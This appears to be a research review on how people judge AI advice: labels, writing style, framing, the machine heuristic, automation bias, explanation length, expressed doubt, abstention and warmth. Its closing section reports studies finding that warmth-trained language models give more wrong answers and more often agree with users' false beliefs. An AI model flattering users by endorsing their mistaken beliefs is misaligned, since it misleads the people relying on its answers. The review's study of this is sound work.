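A chatbot and a financial planner usually write differently, so people who prefer the planner's advice may be responding to the writing or to the planner's name on it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the writing style and the named source independently. They wrote advice on eight decisions, including credit card debt and travel insurance, in three styles, keeping the recommendation, figures and core reasoning the same. The AI style was neutral and analytical. The expert style had the measured tone of a certified financial planner and set out principles and trade-offs. The forum style was chatty and drew on personal experience.

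The researchers asked 285 US adults to rate four pieces of advice each. Some people saw correct source labels, some saw wrong ones and some saw none. The table shows differences in ratings, measured in standard deviations, which can be read roughly like *d*. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| | Clarity and relevance of the advice | Concern that it is harmful or misleading | Knowledge of the source |
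|---|---|---|---|
| Expert style, compared with AI style | +0.33 | −0.25 | +0.14 |
| Forum style, compared with AI style | +0.22 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Expert label, compared with no label | +0.19 | −0.17* | +0.23 |
| Forum label, compared with no label | +0.17* | −0.12* | +0.09* |
| AI label, compared with no label | +0.08* | −0.14* | +0.05* |

Style had a broader effect than the labels, changing all three judgements. The expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, and the AI label made no clear difference to any of the judgements. Expert-style advice was also the most popular when people ranked all three versions side by side, with about 47% putting it first overall and 48% among those who saw no labels.

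Although style had the broader effect, the expert label raised ratings of overall quality by 0.25 and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21, compared with 0.21 and 0.17 for the expert style. The study was also better at detecting effects of style, because every participant saw all three styles but only some saw labels. It could therefore have missed a modest effect of the AI label.

Some of the response to style may be a response to content. Three independent readers agreed that the recommendation, facts and core reasoning matched across styles, but they flagged possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions. Style can also affect the merit of advice, since it is useful to set out the trade-offs of a decision.

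The 0.47 rise in quality ratings for AI-style advice with an expert label, mentioned earlier, comes from a companion paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. This result is probably not independent confirmation, because the two papers have the same authors, design and number of participants, and appear to analyse the same data.

There are other reasons to treat 0.47 as a high estimate. It comes from a descriptive analysis that the researchers say should not be taken as confirmatory causal evidence, and it covers only AI-style advice. Kapadia and colleagues tested whether a label's effect depended on the style of the advice and found no sign that it did, so the average of 0.25 across all styles is a safer estimate for the expert label.

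The expert label also raised ratings of how well AI-style advice fitted the person's situation by 0.47. A correct AI label raised them by 0.40, and wrong labels, which credited the advice to an online community for some participants and an expert for others, raised them by 0.42. These increases were similar, so people may have preferred advice with a stated source, largely regardless of whether that source was an expert.

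### Comfort and care from a machine

An AI label seems to do more harm when people want understanding or comfort. In an experiment from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot. The chatbot's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants in this experiment felt equally heard by the chatbot and the humans when all the replies were labelled accurately.

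In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label alone by having AI write every reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found replies they attributed to a human more empathic and supportive than those they attributed to AI, and the replies produced more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. In one study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and then read a reply that supposedly came from an AI or from another participant. The more people believed that AI had helped to write a reply labelled as human, the less empathic they found it.

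In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025), a doctoral student, repeated that study with a newer language model and found the effect again. Zhao's estimate was larger, but with 272 people, its margin of error easily includes the original figure.

Labels also affect how people judge advice meant for someone else. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people answers to patients' questions about topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote every answer, and a doctor edited and checked it. They labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or both. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4, and varied the label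 independently of the true author.

| Study | What people rated | Participants | Advantage of a human label over an AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, study 1a | A reply to their own experience | 725 | Empathy 0.34 |
| Zhao | A reply to their own experience | 272 | Empathy 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, study 1 | Medical advice to others | 1,050 | Empathy 0.27, reliability 0.28 |
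| Reis and colleagues, study 2 | Medical advice to others | 1,230 | Willingness to follow it, at least 0.31 |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 1 | Relationship advice to others | 641 | No clear effect |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | Relationship advice to others | 500 | Emotional empathy 0.21, quality 0.26 |

The null result in the first relationship experiment is weak evidence against the other results. Of the 931 people who began it, 288 could not correctly recall their instructions at the end, which suggests that the label was easy to miss. The researchers excluded them, but those who remained may not have paid much attention to the label either. Quality ratings still favored the human label, as usual. It raised ratings by 0.12 points on a five-point scale for human-written advice and 0.22 points for AI-written advice, although these differences did not meet the study's strict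 standard of evidence. In the second experiment, the researchers displayed the label on every page and found small effects.

Festor and colleagues show that the text can matter more than the label. In their second experiment, people rated the AI-written advice higher in quality than the human-written advice by 0.53, about twice the effect of the label. Even in the first experiment, correctly labelled AI-written advice averaged 3.91, compared with 3.64 for correctly labelled human-written advice. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent research, describes much the same pattern, in which people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language but rate the same text lower when they believe AI wrote it.

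Lower ratings do not necessarily mean that people will avoid AI. In the second medical study, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Nearly the same share saved the link whether they believed the service was an AI (18.5%) or a doctor (19.3%). However, saving a link shows curiosity about a service, not willingness to follow its medical advice.

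Higher ratings also don't mean that people will choose AI. Rubin and colleagues found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar preference and notes that most earlier experiments assigned people a source rather than letting them choose.

### Accuracy or error, gain or loss

Few studies have tested how the wording of facts about an AI system affects people's responses. The most relevant experiment is in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Before people worked with an AI system, the researchers told one group what percentage of its recommendations were wrong and another what percentage were correct. A control group got no figure.

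Only the comparison between people who read about errors and people who read about correct recommendations isolates the effect of wording, because both groups learn the same fact. If people who read about errors behave differently from the control group, the cause could be the wording or the information that the system makes mistakes. The paper's main conclusion, that warning people about AI error makes them less likely to pick up the system's biases, is therefore mostly relevant to warning labels. It does not establish how much difference it makes to say "95% right" instead of "5% wrong".

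Evidence on presenting an AI's recommendation as a gain or a loss is scarcer still. A program recommending an operation could report that 90 in 100 patients survive it or that 10 in 100 die. Research on medical decisions without AI suggests that the wording would matter. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) gave 500 students medical problems with either positive or negative wording, on questions such as how well a drug works and which treatment to choose. All five kinds of framing changed the students' answers. In a well-known problem about a disease outbreak, students preferred the cautious option when the wording was positive and the risky one when it was negative.

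It is reasonable to expect a similar effect with AI, but its size could differ. People forgive algorithms less readily than humans, so an error rate might put them off a program more than it would put them off a doctor. An experiment could test this by giving a program and a doctor the same track record and describing it to some people as an accuracy rate and to others as an error rate.

Wording can mislead even more when people compare two systems. If one program is right 96% of the time and another 98%, a seller can truthfully say that the second is "two percentage points more accurate" or that it makes "half as many errors". The second description sounds much more impressive. How much the difference matters depends on how many cases the system handles and how serious each mistake is.

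### When is a label effect a bias?

In both medical studies, the label changed ratings of reliability but not of comprehensibility, as one would expect if people were using it to fill a gap in their knowledge. Most patients cannot tell whether medical advice is correct, so it is sensible for them to consider whether a doctor wrote it, but they can tell whether it is easy to understand.

The financial study is less reassuring because the expert label raised a combined rating of readability, clarity of reasoning and relevance, most of which people could judge from the text itself. It was reasonable to think that a certified planner knew more than an unnamed source, but the label had no bearing on how easy the text was to read.

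People can give a label too much weight even when it is relevant. Reis and colleagues found that people rated advice labelled as coming from an AI and a doctor together no higher than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. If people mark AI down because it lacks a doctor's knowledge, a doctor's involvement should restore some of their confidence. In the second study, the label said that the doctor had revised and added to the AI's answer, which gave people less reason to suspect that the doctor had merely signed off on it. Doubts about accuracy do not easily explain why the doctor's involvement made no difference.

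Empathy is different because it partly concerns the sender. To measure emotional empathy, Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to those of the person receiving the advice. Someone who thinks AI has no feelings should give a lower rating after learning that an AI wrote the advice. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. Zhao found a clear difference for those aspects of empathy, but not for understanding what the person felt.

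The lower quality ratings in the second relationship experiment are harder to classify because they measured how satisfied people would be to receive the advice. Someone who wants comfort from another person has a reason to be less satisfied with advice from a machine, however good it is, but someone who only wants to know whether to end a relationship has no such reason.

People sometimes draw sensible conclusions from misleading labels. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The researchers attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. If a journalist wrote the article and used AI only to tidy the grammar, the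 main problem is the vague label, not the reader's reasoning. Similarly, people who trust AI advice because it carries a false expert label have been deceived, but their trust in experts may be reasonable.

A system's name can also be informative to someone who knows nothing else about it, since things called "robots" tend to differ from things called "statistical models". But a patient who has used the same X-ray program for a year learns nothing about its accuracy when the hospital renames it. Langer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that names may matter less when people know how a system was evaluated or that it was right in 95% of cases.

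Researchers often consider it irrational to respond differently to "95% right" and "5% wrong", because the statements are logically equivalent. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes that logical equivalence is a general standard of rational behaviour. One reason to agree is that people choose their words for a purpose. A hospital that volunteers a program's error rate may be hinting that the errors are worth worrying about, and a patient can reasonably take the hint. If the hospital gives both figures together, however, the patient can infer little from their order. A patient who would accept the program when the accuracy comes first, but refuse it when the error rate comes first, is responding only to the presentation.

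## General beliefs about machines used as shortcuts

The label "AI" often brings to mind a general belief about machines, such as that they are impartial or that they cannot understand people. A person can then use this belief to accept or reject a particular decision without examining it.

### The machine heuristic

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. Sundar (2008) argued in *The MAIN Model* that features of websites and devices bring such rules to mind. One of them is the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, precise and free of personal motives. When a cue tells people that the source is a machine, they recall this belief and apply it to whatever they are judging. A reader who learns that a computer picked the day's news stories may conclude that the selection is unbiased, without looking at which stories it left out.

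According to Sundar, people use a general belief about machines as a shortcut only if they notice the cue, the belief comes readily to mind, and it is relevant to the judgement. For example, the belief that machines are objective is relevant to choosing news stories but has little to do with whether a letter of condolence is kind. People sometimes use such shortcuts deliberately, as part of a careful analysis.

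Sundar's evidence included an earlier experiment in which people read identical news stories. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. But they liked the stories best when they thought other readers had chosen them, which Sundar attributed to a different heuristic, that popular things are good. Researchers can easily find a heuristic to fit each result afterwards, so a better test measures people's beliefs separately.

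*Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) studied 160 people who made airline reservations through either a machine or a human agent. People were more likely to give their credit card details to the machine. Those who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic were more willing to give the machine their details than those who believed in it less, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human. This fits the idea that the machine cue works by bringing the belief to mind.

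Sundar told Penn State that people may trust machines with private information because machines don't gossip or plan to misuse it, but he warned that the people who run the machines might. The safety of a customer's card number depends mainly on the company that stores it, so the customer may be right about the program but wrong to rely on that to keep the number safe.

Sundar also expected a humanlike interface to weaken the machine heuristic and make people feel they were dealing with a social being, which might make emotional content more credible. If the heuristic does weaken, a chatbot that talks like a friend should benefit less from a reputation for objectivity than a plain program.

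### Measuring the belief

Researchers measure belief in the machine heuristic by asking people how far they agree with statements about machines. Early versions were crude. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, used three statements: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions do not harm others. People's answers scored only 0.56 for consistency on a standard index that normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. This is unsurprising, since someone can think that machines are objective and still doubt that they make better ethical decisions.

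*Machine heuristic* (2024), a later paper with the same main title as Sundar and Kim's, describes a seven-item scale based on three surveys with 1,129 people in total. In the first survey, 270 people answered open-ended questions, and the other two were used to test and refine the resulting items. The descriptions of machines fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The stereotype of machines therefore includes both strengths and faults.

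### Objective but rigid

Researchers call the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements the negative machine heuristic. Someone who holds this belief can also believe that machines are impartial. For example, a job applicant may expect a hiring program to ignore her accent but fail to understand why she took two years off work.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults a fact-checker that was either human or AI. It judged news by evidence or by typical features of fake news, or it gave no explanation. People's trust depended on how strongly the interface brought each belief to mind. The negative belief was more likely to come up when the system relied on evidence, perhaps because weighing evidence seems to need human judgement. Liao told Penn State that the two beliefs offset each other. An experiment may therefore find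 equal trust in AI and humans even when both beliefs affect trust, because their effects cancel out.

People also differ in which belief they apply. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) reports that the belief people applied to automated content moderation depended on their trust in other people, fear of AI, politics and level of technology use. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news outlet's reputation. The two experiments took place in the US and UK during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, so these political differences may have changed.

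The AI label may also be losing its effect. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and the tweet as more accurate, but whether the source was human or AI made no clear difference overall. In an unplanned analysis, it made a difference only among strong believers.

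Jung and colleagues conclude that people still notice the label but no longer respond to it consistently. Another possibility is that some people agree with most statements and rate most things generously. They would score high on the belief scale and also rate the tweet highly, whoever wrote it. Researchers could check for this by asking people to rate something unrelated to machines.

### Rational superstition

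In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who believe AI predictions about themselves also believe astrology. They recruited 300 people online and analysed responses from the 238 who gave complete answers and passed attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a game in which they invested a virtual $10,000 over ten rounds.

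Participants then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology and personality psychology. All the predictions were generic and written in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Everyone rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction seemed on a seven-point scale.

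People who believed the astrological or personality prediction more also tended to believe the AI prediction more. Each extra point of belief in the astrological prediction went with 0.31 extra points for the AI prediction, and each extra point for the personality prediction went with 0.46, holding belief in the other prediction and a range of personal characteristics constant. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a paranormal belief scale also rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. A more analytic thinking style had no clear association with belief in the AI prediction (0.13 points per point on the thinking scale, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26).

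Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", an idea from the philosopher Alexander Wilson, who argued that optimism about technology can involve an almost superstitious faith in its power. Their results are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. The three predictions had different opening lines but then made nearly the same claims in the same words. Anyone who thought of themselves as a rational investor had a reason to find all three flattering versions accurate, whatever they thought of AI or astrology, which probably inflated the correlations. The paranormal scale also included ordinary religious beliefs, such as belief in God, so a high score did not necessarily mean that someone was superstitious.

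Participants rated the astrological prediction 0.66 points less valid than the AI one. This makes sense, given that they thought the AI prediction drew on how they had just played the investment game, which is better evidence about how they invest than their star sign is.

Lee and colleagues also say that people generally found the AI predictions convincing, but this was mainly true of the flattering ones. Among women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group for their statistical model, the flattering AI prediction scored 5.10 for validity and the unflattering one scored 3.91, just below the midpoint of the scale. A better test would word each source's prediction differently and make some predictions fit how people had actually played, so that it could separate faith in the source from agreement with the description.

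### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's output without checking it, even when it is wrong. It differs from algorithm appreciation, which is the judgement that advice deserves more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Either can occur without the other. For example, a tired radiologist with a low opinion of a program may still approve its results without looking at the scans. Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in the output and counting how many errors people miss.

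In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggested figure.

Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work made people reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no clear difference after adjusting for other factors.

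A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Participants had to spot the errors themselves, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues had shown theirs the true results. This may explain why their participants abandoned algorithms after seeing them err.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This fits the idea that a good opinion of machines leads people to check less carefully, but the sceptics may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

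People can study a table carefully and still miss a mistake if they do not understand the rule it breaks. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

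*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) compared how well 51 Hungarian high-school students could detect osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI system. The two sessions were 28 days apart. The system was deliberately imperfect and agreed with the labels in the public image collection 70% of the time. In the AI session, students made their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

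The researchers scored the decisions twice, against the original labels and against the judgements of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel considered 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify, so the researchers left those out of the main analysis.

| | Original labels, 50 images | Panel's judgements, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
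| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Could the gain be chance? | Unlikely | Yes, in the main analysis |
| Decisions that accepted a wrong AI answer | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Share of wrong AI answers accepted | 52% | 35% |

The AI's benefit and the amount of over-reliance therefore both depended on who decided the right answer. The panel's judgements may not be correct either, since its members often disagreed before discussing the images.

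Even the lower figures for over-reliance overstate how often the AI led students to a wrong answer. By the original labels, students accepted a wrong AI answer in about 400 decisions. But across all decisions, they changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times after seeing the AI's answer. So in at least 85% of the cases counted as over-reliance, they had already made the same mistake before seeing it. The AI's agreement may have discouraged them from reconsidering, but it did not give them the wrong answer. In 184 decisions, students changed a wrong answer to a right one.

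These students had no medical training, so the percentages do not measure how often radiologists accept wrong AI answers. The students also had to make their own diagnosis first, which may have made them less likely to follow the AI.

### Does distrust of people lead to trust in AI?

Someone who thinks officials are corrupt or doctors are careless may turn to a machine because it seems less likely to share those faults. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. For each, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance.

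The students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. They chose AI most often for factual questions, and in a group of nine situations they chose it 74% of the time. The researchers used a machine-learning model to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was popular. Students who had reported less trust in adults, peers and priests were more likely to choose it.

The models predicted poorly, however. Their ability to tell students who chose AI from those who did not ranged from 0.54 to 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They classified between 61% and 71% of choices correctly. Guessing "AI" every time would probably have done as well, since AI received 74% of the choices across the nine situations where it was most popular.

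The results also have a simpler explanation than deferred trust. The students had to pick one source, so those who thought less of adults were more likely to pick something else, even if their opinion of AI had not changed. Distrust of people also cannot fully explain why students chose AI, because on average they trusted adults (3.67) and peers (3.58) more than AI (3.16). They may have asked AI about the light bulb because it was likely to give the right answer.

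Research on content moderation offers some support, because people who distrusted others tended to view machines more positively. But this is also a correlation, and something else, such as a bad experience with human moderators, could explain both attitudes. A stronger test would show a random half of participants real cases of biased human decisions, then ask everyone to rate an AI system without comparing it to a human. If the cases raised those ratings, distrust of people would be increasing trust in AI. If they only made people more likely to choose AI over a human, they would have made the human less attractive without increasing trust in AI.

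### When it makes sense not to check

Sundar describes people as "cognitive misers", who spend no more mental effort than they need to. This can be sensible when a system is usually right and checking it takes time. Leaving aside the risk of rejecting a correct answer, a check is worth making when

error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose a clerk who earns $30 an hour reviews emissions figures extracted by an AI system. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. At that pace, each check would cost 40 cents in wages. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the clerk catches 77% of its errors, each check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.77 = 0.0385 errors. Checking is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 0.40/0.0385, or about $10.

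| AI error rate | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than (clerk catches 77%) | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than (clerk catches 31%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $13 |
| 5% | $10 | $26 |
| 1% | $52 | $129 |

The second column uses the catch rate for figures from the wrong year or category, and the third uses the rate for errors that required knowledge of the rules to catch. Checking is least worthwhile when the AI is accurate and the clerk is poor at spotting its mistakes.

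Checking can also add errors. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, and the clerk replaces 5% of the correct ones with wrong figures. The clerk fixes about 38 of the 50 errors but introduces about 48 new ones. In this example, checking increases the total number of errors if the clerk makes more than about 4% of the correct figures wrong.

A person who relies on a good system without checking may therefore be acting reasonably, but only if they know roughly how often it is wrong on the kind of case at hand. They cannot get this error rate from a general belief that machines are precise, and if they never check, they have little chance of learning it or noticing when it changes. Even 100 perfect checks that find no mistakes are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

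The defence also depends on the stakes. A missed tumour costs far more than $129, so the same calculation that justifies accepting a film recommendation unchecked would usually justify examining a scan, provided the examiner can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The person who saves time by not checking is also often not the one harmed by a mistake. A radiologist who approves a program's results unread may finish work earlier, but the patient bears the risk and probably believes a doctor has looked at the scan.

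## Explanations, confidence, warmth and flattery

The way an AI system's answer is written can persuade people who do not check whether it is correct. In the financial advice experiment described earlier, writing style affected people's judgements more broadly than the source label did. A chatbot may give reasons, admit doubt, sound friendly or tell users that they are right. Some of these features are evidence about a decision, and a sound reason is about the best evidence a person can have. But developers can also change any of them without improving the decisions.

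### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK on why people follow a chatbot's moral advice. Participants read everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

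In the first experiment, 189 people read advice in favour of one option, written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 14 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and the supposed author made no clear difference. However, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 58 out of 100 compared with 51 for ChatGPT.

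The second experiment tested whether a bad track record matters. After answering a dilemma, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38.

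Everyone then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from the same chatbot, and answered again. When the chatbot had been useful, selfish advice moved answers about 24 points further in the selfish direction than generous advice did. The gap was about 29 points when the chatbot had been useless. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance. These results make it unlikely that a bad record weakened the advice's effect by more than about 5 points.

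People may have been justified in ignoring the record, because the advice came with reasons, which can be good even when the adviser is poor. The third experiment therefore varied the reasons. After using the useful chatbot, 663 people read selfish advice in one of three versions.

| Version | Advice about the laptop | Average change in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education or new technology | About 10 points more selfish |
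| No reasons | A bare recommendation, then the facts of the dilemma again | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated | 7 points more generous |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons could be due to chance. People noticed when the reasons were missing and rated the chatbot as less trustworthy, but they followed its recommendation about as closely. Landes and colleagues report that Krügel and colleagues found much the same in a 2026 study, in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation on whether to sacrifice someone did not make it more influential.

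Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot when its advice "seems good enough", and stop only when something in it looks wrong. The results fit that conclusion, but even the advice without reasons repeated that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason to break the promise. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without any advice, so some of the change could have come from second thoughts. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of about *d* = 0.25, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from good reasons. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, which makes that result more tentative.

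An explanation is a fair signal of quality when the reader can check its claims, or when a wrong answer would have been hard to defend. Language models have made the second condition rare. GPT-4o wrote fluent arguments both for keeping the promise to the uncle and for breaking it, so only the content of an argument, not its existence, could be evidence for either choice.

### Longer answers

A long explanation can look like careful work. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had language models answer exam and trivia questions and explain their answers. They then asked 301 Americans how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when answers with longer explanations were no more accurate.

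People also overestimated the models' overall accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected a more typical mix would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length deliberately. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all well behind current ones, so the size of the overestimate may have changed.

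The length of a reply is weak evidence of its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five models on factual and medical questions and found that each extra 100 characters in a reply went with 0.32 percentage points fewer errors. On that estimate, a reply 1,000 characters longer is about 3 percentage points less likely to be wrong. It is therefore reasonable for a reader to be slightly more confident in a longer answer, but not much more confident.

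Supporting material can also raise confidence in the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of AI explanations, retrieved evidence or both. Their confidence was low without help, but with it averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgements were wrong.

### Expressed doubt

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations to open with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. More confident wording led people to think an answer was more likely to be right. When the wording matched the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which participants never saw, people judged the model's accuracy better and could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones.

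Doubt is a fair signal if the system expresses it more often when it is wrong. Equal hedging on every answer cannot help users tell good advice from bad, and neither can a source label that never changes. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an AI search engine's first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both people's trust and their agreement with its answers. Whether that helps depends on how many of the answers they reject are wrong.

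If a model sounds certain about everything, its confident tone doesn't help users judge whether a particular answer is correct. Users who have seen only a few of its answers can't easily tell that it always sounds this way.

### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a program is right on 80 of 100 questions, but on only 10 of the hardest 20. If it declines those 20, it will be right on 70 of the remaining 80, or 87.5%, and users should give its advice more weight. If it declines 20 questions at random, its accuracy on the rest will stay at about 80%, and users will learn nothing from its refusals.

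Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond when an AI abstains from giving advice. They analysed data from 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several bad ones. People chose, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

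For some participants, the AI advised on every decision. For others, it displayed "No advice available" on two of them. These participants had read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but the researchers had picked those two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to it.

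| | AI advised every time | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall of about 5 points among less confident people could be due to chance, but there is clearer evidence that the two groups responded differently to the silences. Their responses depended on how skilled they thought they were, since their actual accuracy on the first attempt did not predict how they responded.

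Sometimes declining to give advice mainly kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept the AI's recommendations. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance was about 60% in both conditions before the AI first declined. Afterwards it was 67% for those whose AI sometimes declined and 41% for those who received advice every time. The AI's recommendations were good throughout, so the experts who always received advice became less willing to take good advice as they got more of it.

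Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort when the AI sometimes declined, perhaps because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinion. But the researchers calculated that lower effort accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance among these experts. Irritation may also have played a part. In cases where one group saw no advice, the other group saw a recommendation to swap to a different option, even when their own choice was already good. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements people saw and their later acceptance, but with only 115 self-rated experts in total, they could easily have missed one.

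The self-rated experts also did not become noticeably more confident in the AI's recommendations, as they should have if they had concluded that it gave advice only when its confidence was high. Their behaviour seems to have changed more because they felt relieved than because they had inferred this. The change happened to help them, because all the advice was good. If the advice had been worse, the same relief would have led them to accept more mistakes.

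### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model to sound warmer affects its accuracy, using five models from 2024 that ranged from a small open model to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same meaning. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on questions with known answers.

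In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. It grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the research gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one may treat it as an interesting idea.

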